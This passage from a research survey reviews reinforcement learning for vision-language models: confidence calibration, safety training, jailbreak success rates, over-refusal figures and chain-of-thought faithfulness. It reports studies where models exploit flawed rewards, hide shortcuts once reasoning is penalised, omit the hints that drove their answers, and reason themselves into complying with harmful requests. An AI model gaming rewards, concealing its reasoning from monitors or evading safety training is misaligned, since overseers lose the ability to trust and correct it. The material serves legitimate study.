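The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. If visual confidence is 0.2 and reasoning confidence is 1, the harmonic mean is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6.

The training data have no labels for whether a description is correct, so Xiao and colleagues estimate this from the model's own predictions. They mask 80% of the image and measure how much the predicted tokens of the description change, as an average KL divergence $D$. They also measure the entropy $H$ of the predictions with the intact image. The visual certainty score is

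$$S=\log D-\log H.$$

A description scores well if it depends on the image and the model wrote it with little hesitation. The method then rescales the scores within each batch to give a value $s$ between 0 and 1. The full reward is

$$R = a-2(\Phi-a)^2-0.4(c_v-s)^2.$$

When a response has a negative advantage, the penalty on each token of its description also changes by up to 10%, rising for visually uncertain tokens and falling for visually certain ones.

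The stand-in is reasonable but imperfect. Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 of the untrained model's descriptions, and the score separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. But a confident misreading can also score well, as with PAPO's bonus. The rescaling also makes $s$ relative to the batch. An average description gets about 0.5 whether most of the batch is right or wrong, so training doesn't make $c_v$ a true probability.

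The reward can also work against the purpose of the visual score. Trace A in the three-cups example invents a shelf but reaches the right answer. Suppose the masking test correctly gives the trace's description an $s$ of 0.2, and the model's reasoning confidence is 1. Because the answer is right, the second term pushes the combined confidence towards 1. The reward is then highest at a visual confidence of about 0.7, well above 0.2.

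Giving the calibration term a weight of 2 also removes RLCR's guarantee. Ignoring the visual term, a model with a 25% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.125 if it reports 25% confidence, but 0 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence. Accuracy rose during training, so there is no sign that the models exploited this.

### How much VL-Calibration helped

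Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 questions and tested on thirteen benchmarks, most of them mathematical. The table shows averages for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 70.4 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| RLCR with two confidence scores | 70.1 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual certainty reward added | 71.5 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Token adjustment added (full method) | 72.7 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

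Splitting the confidence score in two made almost no difference until the visual score had its own training signal. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the full method lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.401 to 0.071, compared with 0.171 for the strongest earlier method. RLCR beat ordinary verifiable-reward training, another of the baselines, on both accuracy and calibration.

The average calibration error combines very different results on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The 4B model's ECE was 0.026 on held-out questions from the training dataset but 0.335 on the university-level questions of MMMU-Pro, only slightly better than the best earlier method's 0.340. The average may therefore not apply to a hospital's own scans.

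Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, and recorded the average confidence of the 4B models.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

Without the diagram, the untrained model's stated confidence was still about 70%, while the VL-Calibration model's was 22%. Some of that drop reflects lower confidence in general, but the gap between confidence with and without the diagram also grew from 0.228 to 0.616. The trained model had learned to lower its confidence when the visual evidence was missing altogether.

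### Does confidence fall when the image gets worse?

A blurred or noisy scan is a more realistic problem than a missing one. Cui and colleagues train for it by comparing confidence scores, without setting a target for any single score. One loss applies to pairs of rollouts for the same question, in which rollout $i$ is right and rollout $j$ is wrong:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rank}}=\max\big(0,\ 0.05-(c_i-c_j)\big).$$

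One loss is zero only if the right answer's confidence is at least 0.05 higher. The other loss compares a clean image with a corrupted copy and penalises the model unless its confidence is lower on the copy by a margin that can grow with the severity of the corruption. The method converts both losses into rewards and adds them to GRPO's. The table shows ECE averaged over six benchmarks, with clean and corrupted images combined.

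| Model | GRPO alone | With ranking | With corrupted pairs | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 0.359 | 0.336 | 0.358 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.329 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.284 |

Ranking alone made calibration slightly worse in both Qwen models, although it raised accuracy in all three models. Ranking can put right answers above wrong ones without making the confidence values realistic. For example, a model that assigns 95% confidence to right answers and 90% to wrong ones satisfies the ranking loss but is still badly overconfident. AUROC would show whether the order improved, but Cui and colleagues report only accuracy, ECE and the Brier score.

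Combining the losses helped every model, but an ECE near 0.3 is still high. All the questions were multiple choice, and corrupting the images lowered accuracy only slightly. After ordinary GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy was 63.0% on clean images and 61.8% on severely corrupted ones, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall. The corrupted pairs also lowered ECE on clean images, from 0.323 to 0.299, which suggests that they work partly by reducing overconfidence in general.

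Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added increasing amounts of noise to the parts of images that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed almost flat. But they calculated confidence from the probabilities of the model's output tokens, so their result doesn't directly show whether a model's stated confidence would also stay flat.

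One training method rewards a larger difference in confidence between an intact image and a noisy one. It also adds the model's confidence to the reward when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. Adding noise to images lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence measure by 1.39 after training, compared with 0.32 before. But on intact images from MathVision, a competition mathematics test, expected calibration error fell only slightly, from 0.646 to 0.622.

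The form of the reward may explain this, because, like Visual-RFT's confidence reward for boxes, it favours complete certainty in any model that is right more than half the time. Greater sensitivity to damage is useful, but it doesn't by itself make a model's confidence match its accuracy.

### Does confidence depend on the reasoning trace?

A model could also set its confidence by checking its own reasoning steps. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether Qwen3-VL models do this before and after VL-Calibration. They replaced parts of the reasoning trace, hid the trace, and looked at what happened when it contained expressions of doubt.

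The replacement test swapped the description, the reasoning or the answer for an alternative and compared the model's probabilities for each confidence score before and after. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probabilities hardly changed (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1). The ranges cover four mathematics benchmarks.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
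|---|---|---|
| Description | about 40 | 82–90 |
| Reasoning | 18–23 | 34–48 |
| Answer | 58–72 | 78–89 |

Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the model's confidence ignores the trace. But they had asked for alternative descriptions that were consistent with the image and alternative reasoning that kept the same answer. If two descriptions are equally good, confidence ought to stay the same. Replacing the answer is a better test, provided the new answer differs from the original, because two different answers to a mathematics problem can't usually both be right.

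The hiding test blocks the model's attention to its trace when it produces the confidence score, leaving the question, image and answer visible. The trajectory-grounding score TGS-self is the average confidence with the trace visible minus the average with it hidden. TGS-pair is the average confidence after a good trace minus the average after a trace with one planted error in the description, reasoning or answer.

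| | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGS-self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

After calibration training, hiding the whole trace no longer lowered confidence on average. The slightly negative scores suggest that hiding it raised confidence, but the evidence is weak. The 4B score does not differ significantly from zero ($p = 0.322$), and the 8B score's difference from zero is only just significant ($p = 0.049$).

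A TGS-self of zero also doesn't prove that a model ignores its trace. A model that uses its trace properly might gain 0.2 in confidence after reading good reasoning and lose 0.2 after reading bad reasoning, and the two effects could cancel out.

TGS-pair avoids this problem but is still low. A planted error reduced confidence by only 5 to 8 percentage points on average. An independent judge model picked out the faulty version in only about three quarters of a sample, so some errors were hard to spot. Even so, a model that checked its steps carefully should have reacted more strongly. Training didn't help, although the fall for the 4B model is too small to be meaningful.

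To test self-doubt, Yang and colleagues searched traces for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of the 4B model's traces before calibration training and 57.2% afterwards. They kept the final answer fixed and measured confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence containing it. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases before training and 49.0% afterwards. The trained model's confidence therefore shifted more often, but neither model's confidence consistently fell. A fall isn't always appropriate, because confidence can reasonably rise when a model catches and fixes a mistake.

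### How confidence can follow the image but not the steps

These results need not contradict the DynaMath test, in which the VL-Calibration model's confidence collapsed when the image was missing, because the tests remove different things. Without the diagram, the model lacks information it needs to answer, but when only the trace is hidden, it can still compare the answer with the question and the image. A model could look at the photograph of three cups, see the answer "3" and judge it likely to be right without reading the steps in between.

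The main reward in calibration training depends on whether the answer is right, which a model can partly predict from the kind of question. It could state high confidence for simple counting and low confidence for difficult geometry, and training gives it little incentive to do more. VL-Calibration's AUROC of 0.763 is an average over separate benchmarks, so its confidence also helps separate right from wrong answers within a benchmark, but that could still come from how hard each question looks.

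*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found signs that pretrained text-only models already have an internal signal of their uncertainty, and that calibration training mainly improves how they translate this signal into a stated number. If the same is true of vision-language models, training could make the number much more accurate without making the model check its reasoning trace.

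A model can therefore be well calibrated even when its reasoning contains false steps. Trace A gives the right number of cups, so high confidence in its answer is justified despite the imaginary shelf. The separate visual confidence score in VL-Calibration should fall for such a trace. But in the planted-error tests, confidence responded least to errors in the description for every method Yang and colleagues compared.

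## Does reinforcement learning make these models safer?

A well-calibrated model can still give dangerous instructions. Safety training greatly reduces harmful answers, and one recent method does so without making the model refuse more harmless requests. But models trained only to reason better often become less safe, and their reasoning traces can be harmful even when their answers are safe.

### Why images make safety harder

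Suppose someone photographs a poisonous mushroom and asks, "How should I cook this?" The photograph and the question are each harmless, but following a recipe could kill them. To respond safely, a model must recognise the mushroom and connect it with the question. Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* that existing models respond unsafely to between 30% and over 64% of such requests.

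Images can also get around safety training that a model received on text. Many jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training) move part of a harmful request into the image. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared responses to harmful requests with and without their images. Qwen2-VL-7B responded unsafely to 3.6% of the requests when given only the text and to 27.6% when the images were included.

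Part of that increase is unavoidable, because "How should I cook this?" isn't dangerous without the photograph. A fairer test presents the same information in a different form. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced each image with a written caption. On MM-SafetyBench, a jailbreak test, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 66.5% to 48.2%, although the captions may omit harmful details. The rate for Llama 3.2 Vision rose from 38.5% to 58.5%, so some models are safer with captions and others with images.

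### Preference training for safety

Preference optimisation can target harm as well as hallucination. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Twelve models wrote the answers, and GPT-4V compared them in pairs for harmlessness and helpfulness, seeing each pair in both orders to reduce bias.

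The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs, once with DPO and once with PPO. On 265 test questions, many of them harmful, the share of unsafe answers fell from 44.2% to zero with both methods. With DPO, 26.0% of answers were still unsafe after training on 1,000 examples, but only 0.4% were after 10,000.

An automatic judge rated 11.7% of the preferred answers in the training data unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. The trained model therefore seems safer than the answers it learned to prefer, which is possible because it also learned from the rejected ones.

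Helpfulness scores also rose with more data, but the main results don't include how often the model refused harmless requests. That rate matters because a model that had learned to refuse whenever it saw signs of violence would be useless to a radiologist asking about a bullet in an X-ray.

A single preference label also hides the trade-off between the two goals. Safe RLHF-V therefore labels each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. It trains a reward model $R$ on the first set of labels and a cost model $C$ on the second. The cost model also learns to give harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores, so zero marks the boundary. Training then solves

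$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{0\le\lambda\le\lambda_{\max}}\ \Big(-\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]\Big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts during training, much as in Faithful GRPO. Ji and colleagues found that training could collapse without the upper limit $\lambda_{\max}$. Because the formula uses an average, very safe answers to some requests can offset a harmful answer to another.

GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. On the team's own test set, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 57.9% of comparisons on safety and 77.0% on helpfulness after Safe RLHF-V. Training with PPO for safety alone gave a safety win rate of 95.7%, while training with DPO for helpfulness alone gave one of 23.5%. Safe RLHF-V improved both qualities but gave up much of the possible gain in safety. Win rates don't measure how many answers were still harmful, and the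 main results again omit refusals of harmless requests.

The cost model, which scores harm, needed more training data than the reward model, which scores helpfulness. With 5,000 examples, the reward model matched 82.2% of the labels and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than chance. With 30,000 examples, the cost model reached 80.4%.

### SafeGRPO: labels that a program can check

A program can't easily check whether a free-form answer is safe, so *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write safety labels that a program can compare with stored ones.

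The researchers first collected about 3,000 pairs of images and instructions. GPT-5 rated the safety of each image, each text and each combination from 0 to 10. The researchers labelled scores of 3 or less "unsafe" and scores of 7 or more "safe", and discarded pairs with scores in between or with low confidence.

During training, each rollout follows a fixed sequence:

1. The model describes the image.
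2. It labels the image safe or unsafe.
3. It labels the text.
4. It labels the combination.
5. It summarises the risk, then either refuses or answers.

The reward is

$$R = F\,(0.5\,R_{\text{label}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. If the label for the combination is wrong, both other terms are 0. If it is right, $R_{\text{label}}$ is 0.5 plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is also right. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the model then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. A program detects refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" and "cannot". The table applies these rules to the mushroom question.

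| Image label | Text label | Combination label | Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Refuses | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Refuses | 0.875 |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Gives a recipe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Refuses | 0 |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Gives a recipe | 0 |

GRPO then compares eight rollouts for each request, so the partial credit in the third row can reinforce harmful answers. If seven rollouts miss the danger and one labels it correctly but still gives the recipe, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces the recipe along with the label. This should matter less once some rollouts refuse.

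The rules also do not check the text around the labels, so a trace could describe the mushroom as a tomato, label everything correctly and earn the full reward. SafeGRPO therefore rewards a form of answer consistency, in which the combination label agrees with the behaviour, but it does not check visual grounding.

Rong and colleagues compared SafeGRPO with supervised fine-tuning on two other datasets: VLGuard, which has short safety responses, and Think in Safety, from Lou and colleagues, which has reasoning traces about safety. GPT-4o-mini rated the safety of each response, and the table shows those ratings rescaled to 0 to 100. SIUO tests models on requests in which a harmless image and a harmless text are dangerous together. General ability is average accuracy on five ordinary benchmarks.

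| Model and training | Safety under jailbreaks | Safety on SIUO | Harmless requests refused (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 90.6 | 89.9 | 27.0 | 76.3 |
| + VLGuard | 96.9 | 90.4 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| + Think in Safety | 97.9 | 91.3 | 68.7 | 58.7 |
| + SafeGRPO | 99.2 | 93.9 | 24.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 89.3 | 86.5 | 21.0 | 78.0 |
| + VLGuard | 97.0 | 90.5 | 95.0 | 16.9 |
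| + Think in Safety | 97.7 | 88.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| + SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 94.3 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

Of the three, only SafeGRPO improved safety without increasing refusals. The refusal test uses requests chosen to look risky, so refusal rates would be lower in everyday use.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the methods also used different data. The supervised models' general ability fell sharply, but Rong and colleagues attribute such drops partly to models abandoning the required answer format. After VLGuard training, for example, the 4B model scored 7.2% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. A fairer baseline would be the model fine-tuned on good responses to SafeGRPO's own 3,000 requests.

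SafeGRPO also trains the model to refuse whenever the combination is unsafe, although the most useful reply to the mushroom question is a warning. Deng and Xing's team train for such replies with on-policy self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model receives a note that describes the evidence in the image and text, along with the user's plausible purposes. The model in training doesn't see the note. It generates responses and learns to match the copy's token predictions on them.

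This method needs only one rollout per request, and training took 8 hours, compared with 41 for a GRPO-based method. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 43.9% to 53.5% on two tests of combined risks. The notes had to describe intent carefully, because older notes, which often described it as harmful by default, raised the frozen model's refusals from 12.9% to 45.0%.

### Does training for reasoning make models less safe?

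Most reasoning models have no safety objective in their reinforcement learning. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with their base models. Attacks and direct harmful requests succeeded 59.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 28.2% against the base models. The paper calls this loss of safety the "reasoning tax".

The size of the loss depended on the type of request. The figures below are the paper's harm ratings (from 0 to 5), averaged over its ten categories of MM-SafetyBench requests.

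| Model | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| R1-Onevision | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Most of the loss in safety was on plainly harmful requests, which the base model usually refused, because it was already vulnerable to jailbreaks. Some of that loss may come from the prompt. Fang and colleagues used a template that made the reasoning models think before answering, but they apparently didn't use it for the base models, and the template itself could make refusals less likely.

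Lou and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers isn't the main cause, at least for jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage-point changes from each base model.

| Model | Training | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | Attack success, JailBreaKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | RL only | +0.5 | −3.2 |
| LMM-R1 | RL only | +2.0 | +6.1 |
| R1-Onevision | Supervised traces, then RL | +13.1 | +19.6 |
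| LLaVA-CoT | Supervised traces only | +33.8 | +27.9 |

Attacks became much more successful against the two models that had imitated written traces. A comparison of four models with different bases and data isn't conclusive, but there is similar evidence from text models. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that harmless reasoning training raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 5% to between 60% and 95%, and one affected model had trained on only 1,000 examples. The models' reasoning justified complying, for instance by assuming that the request was for fiction or education. Lou and colleagues found similar justifications in vision-language models.

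The later *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) again found a large loss of safety in R1-Onevision. Attacks on the Hades benchmark succeeded against it 69.1% of the time, compared with 19.1% for its base model. Ghosal and colleagues link such losses to reinforcement learning, but R1-Onevision had supervised training first, as *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) notes.

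The lost safety was easy to recover. Ghosal and colleagues had a safety model score each step of the trace and insert "Wait, think safely" when the score was too low. This cut the success rate to 5.7%, and intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. The training had evidently made safe behaviour less likely without erasing it.

Reasoning can also help a model notice danger. Kimi-VL-Thinking was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than its base model, but its safety score on SIUO was higher (35.9% against 25.0%). *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for safety testing, reports a slightly higher average safety rate for multimodal reasoning models than for other multimodal models (56.3% against 53.8%), but a difference between group averages doesn't show how the training changed any one model.

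### Unsafe traces behind safe answers

A refusal offers limited protection if the user can read a trace that has already given the dangerous details. Lou and colleagues judged traces and answers separately on FigStep, a jailbreak test. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Safe answers (%) | Unsafe traces among safe answers (%) | Unsafe traces among unsafe answers (%) |
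|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 28 | 51 | 59 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 15 | 42 | 64 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 13 | 35 | 61 |
| Skywork-R1V | 14 | 34 | 56 |
| QVQ-Preview | 29 | 15 | 34 |

Half of R1-Onevision's safe answers followed an unsafe reasoning trace. Unsafe traces were almost as common before safe answers as before unsafe ones, so a trace's safety was a poor predictor of the answer's safety.

Fang and colleagues found a much closer link between harmful traces and harmful answers. In their tests, 93.7% of harmful answers followed a harmful trace, compared with 34% to 64% in Lou and colleagues' data. The teams used different requests and different thresholds for harm. Their judges may also have misjudged some traces, since a trace can discuss a danger to explain a refusal. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 models built to detect unsafe content and found them much less reliable on traces than on prompts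 or answers.

The problem remains in newer reasoning models. *Chain of Risk* (2026) tested each model on about 41,000 prompts. In every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, the reasoning traces were on average more harmful than the answers.

Training a model to give safe answers may not make its reasoning safe. In *SAVeR²* (2026), PPO and GRPO made the final answers of reasoning models safe but left their reasoning traces unsafe. The paper's own method, which rewards explicit safety assessments within the trace, made the traces much safer. SafeGRPO also rewards such assessments, but its published results include no separate safety score for traces.

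### Why GRPO's safety signal fades

GRPO's lack of a signal when every rollout earns the same reward is a particular problem for safety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, analysed it for text-only models. If a model responds safely to a request with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both safe and unsafe responses is

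$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With eight rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when $p$ is 0.1 and 8% when $p$ is 0.01. Mixed groups therefore become rare as training makes a model's behaviour more uniform. This is harmless when all the responses in a group are safe, but a group of entirely unsafe responses provides no training signal towards safety on the requests where the model's responses are unsafe. In one of the team's runs, half of the groups were entirely unsafe.

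An entropy bonus, which some developers add to keep responses varied, can make the safety problem worse. Without a safety signal, only the bonus and the KL penalty remain, and together they spread probability more evenly over the responses the model already gives. If the model gives one harmful response 80% of the time and another 20%, equal weights on the two terms would move these rates towards 67% and 33%. Its unsafe responses then become more varied, as Chen and colleagues observed in training.

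Their remedy, Beacon, keeps the rollouts with the largest differences in advantage and also trains the model to imitate a safe reference response to each harmful request. To limit needless refusals, it rewards usefulness on harmless requests and applies a KL penalty only to those. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent. The safety error is the average of the harmful response rates on three tests and the rate of refusing harmless requests.

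| Training | Safety error | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 2.0 |
| Beacon | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The fading signal may not fully explain GRPO's poor result. Selecting rollouts, without the reference responses or the other changes, lowered the reported safety error to 5.2%, even though selection can't create a signal in a group where every reward is the same. Adding the reference responses raised the share of safe rollouts on harmful requests from 24% to 50%, which fits the fading-signal explanation better.

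Apparently no one has published a test of this problem with images, though the formula would apply in the same way. The nearest evidence is from Ghosal and colleagues, who attacked three vision-language models and sampled up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step. Even the safest candidate usually fell below their safety threshold. GRPO would often have no safe rollout to reinforce in such cases. But they sampled single steps from finished models, so their experiment doesn't show how the signal changes during training. SafeGRPO is less exposed to the problem because it uses no entropy bonus and its partial credit can give different rewards to rollouts that all behave unsafely. Its base models also started out fairly safe, and Rong and colleagues don't report how many of its groups had identical rewards.

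## Does rewarding better steps make the reasoning faithful, or only make it read that way?

Methods such as Faithful GRPO reward reasoning traces that describe the image correctly and agree with the answer. A trace can do both without having influenced the answer. There is little direct evidence on whether step rewards also improve causal faithfulness, the degree to which the answer depends on the trace.

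### The argument for doubt

The worry rests on three premises:

1. A step reward depends on the text of the trace, because the judge can't see the computation that produces the answer.
2. The answer doesn't have to come from the written steps.
3. Training can improve the written steps without making the answer depend on them.

If all three are true, a higher score for the steps is no evidence that the model now reaches its answers through them. In the three-cups example, training could replace the imaginary shelf in trace A with a correct description of the desk while the count still came straight from the visual tokens. Step rewards may still change how a model reaches its answers, but we can't tell from the judge's scores whether they did.

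The premise that a model can reach its answer without relying on its written steps is plausible for simple visual questions, where removing the steps often makes little difference to accuracy. It is less plausible for a long calculation that the model can't do without writing it out.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

An accident at Google shows that a model's text and behaviour can separate during training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduce the company's safety work on that model. The details of the accident are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. (A shortcut here is a way of earning reward without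 doing the task as intended.)

Words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts appeared 26% more often in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training signal didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

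If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The run was not part of any production model, and it concerned shortcuts in general, not descriptions of images.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude Mythos Preview, exposing the model's written reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. This was at least the company's second such incident.

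Rewarding only the final output doesn't guarantee an informative reasoning trace either. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three text-only models with flawed rewards that depended only on the final output. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit every time, sometimes writing three times the allowed length, while their traces mainly discussed how to stay within it. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the flawed reward.

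The models' reasoning traces followed the prompt, even though their outputs followed the reward. When Yan and Hewitt added a description of the reward to the prompt during training, the models discussed it openly, and the monitor's scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

Researchers also test whether a trace leaves out causes of the answer. They add a hint to a question, find the cases where it changed the answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known results, which come from Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. After a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

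Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 text questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so some newer models do much better. The exact figures depend on the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

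Models' reasoning mentions cues in images less often than cues in text. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked 12 vision-language models which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. Some questions had a cue in the text, such as a suggested answer, and others had one in the image, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained with reinforcement learning often mentioned the cues that changed their answers, while the other models almost never did. This comparison is rough because it counts VLM-R1 among the others, although its developers used reinforcement learning. Even the models in the reinforcement learning group mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever mentioned the thicker box.

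The same researchers also used two datasets with cues they hadn't planted. In Waterbirds, the background suggests whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and the share of traces that credited the background ranged from 41% to 94% across models. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, gender suggests hair colour because blond hair is more common among the women. Eleven of the twelve models produced no traces that credited gender, and 1% of the other model's traces did.

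That contrast is less stark than it looks. These datasets have no matched pairs of questions, so the researchers couldn't identify which answers a cue had changed. On CelebA, accuracy differed by at most 10 points between helpful and misleading cues, compared with up to 64 points on Waterbirds. Gender therefore probably decided few CelebA answers, and even a model that disclosed every cue it used would have mentioned gender only occasionally.

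Step rewards that check descriptions wouldn't fix this kind of omission. A trace that described both objects correctly but didn't mention the thicker box could still get the top score from the sentence judge in Faithful GRPO. A consistency reward could even make hidden cues harder to detect. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models given a misleading cue sometimes reasoned towards the right answer and then abruptly switched to the cued one. They suggest using such switches as a warning sign. A consistency reward penalises the switch, but a model could avoid the penalty by arguing for the cued answer from the start.

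### Why step rewards might still work

Penalising admissions differs from rewarding true descriptions because a model can hide a shortcut just by leaving something out, but it has to extract information from an unfamiliar image to describe it correctly. On this view, training can't improve the steps without affecting the answer's source, because the model must compute something new to write the better description and then has that description available when it answers. The argument is strongest for specific claims, such as the number of cups, since a model can make vague claims true without looking closely. But it doesn't guarantee that the answer uses the description.

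Faithful GRPO's gain in accuracy is another reason to doubt that premise, although better perception could have improved the descriptions and the answers separately. Reasoning steps and answers also don't always improve together. Liu and colleagues studied models that insert zoomed-in crops into their traces and found no consistent relationship between crop quality and accuracy.

A separate judge confirmed Faithful GRPO's gain in grounding, so the descriptions probably did improve. But that judge also saw only the text and the image, so its finding is consistent with all three premises.

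A more radical reply is that the whole argument is correct but doesn't matter much. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Likewise, if a trace points to a visible break in a bone, a radiologist can confirm it on the scan, whatever computation produced the diagnosis. Li and colleagues chose to work on perceptual faithfulness partly because people can check each step against the image, whereas the link to the model's decision depends on internals they can't access. They also hypothesise that reasoning grounded in the image will tend to agree with the model's behaviour, but the hint tests show how a true description can omit a cause of the model's answer.

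The reply works well for checking a single answer but less well for predicting the next one. Suppose many of the fractures in a model's training scans had arrows pointing at them, and the model learned to rely on the arrows. Its traces could describe each of those fractures correctly, but the model might miss a fracture that had no arrow. A radiologist who had checked all the earlier traces would have had no warning.

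### Changing one claim at a time

An experiment could directly test whether the reasoning is faithful. Suppose a model is shown an image of three cups, writes "one on the left, one in the middle, one on the right", and answers 3. The experimenter then changes one of those claims, or the matching part of the image, and has the model answer again.

| Change | Answer if it depends on the trace | Answer if it depends directly on the image |
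|---|---|---|
| Trace now has "two on the right" | 4 | 3 |
| Right-hand cup erased, old trace kept | 3 | 2 |
| Right-hand cup erased, model writes a new trace | 2 | 2 |

The new trace in the bottom row shows whether the written claims change when the image does, but it can't separate the two explanations. If the cup is missing from the image, a causally faithful and well-grounded model should leave it out of its trace.

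The experimenter also needs to let the model continue writing, then read what it adds. A model that corrects the planted error, as models occasionally did in Zhao and colleagues' tests, will answer 3 even if it relies on its trace. Changing an irrelevant claim, such as the colour of the desk, is a useful control because the answer should stay the same.

To test a step reward, an experimenter would make the same edits to the model's written reasoning before training, after ordinary GRPO and after GRPO with the step reward. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is necessary because any further training could change how closely a model follows its own reasoning. The experimenter would measure how often the answer changes to the one the edited reasoning implies, rather than how far accuracy falls.

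Balasubramanian and colleagues chose not to edit traces, pointing out that an edited trace is unlike the model's normal input and that some hidden factor could shape both the original trace and the answer. Replacing internal activations instead of words, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did with text, avoids the first problem. This would be harder with images, because a single visual claim may draw on many visual tokens.

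### The nearest existing test

Liu and colleagues have come closest to this experiment, although their reward applies to crops instead of sentences. They start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and train it with

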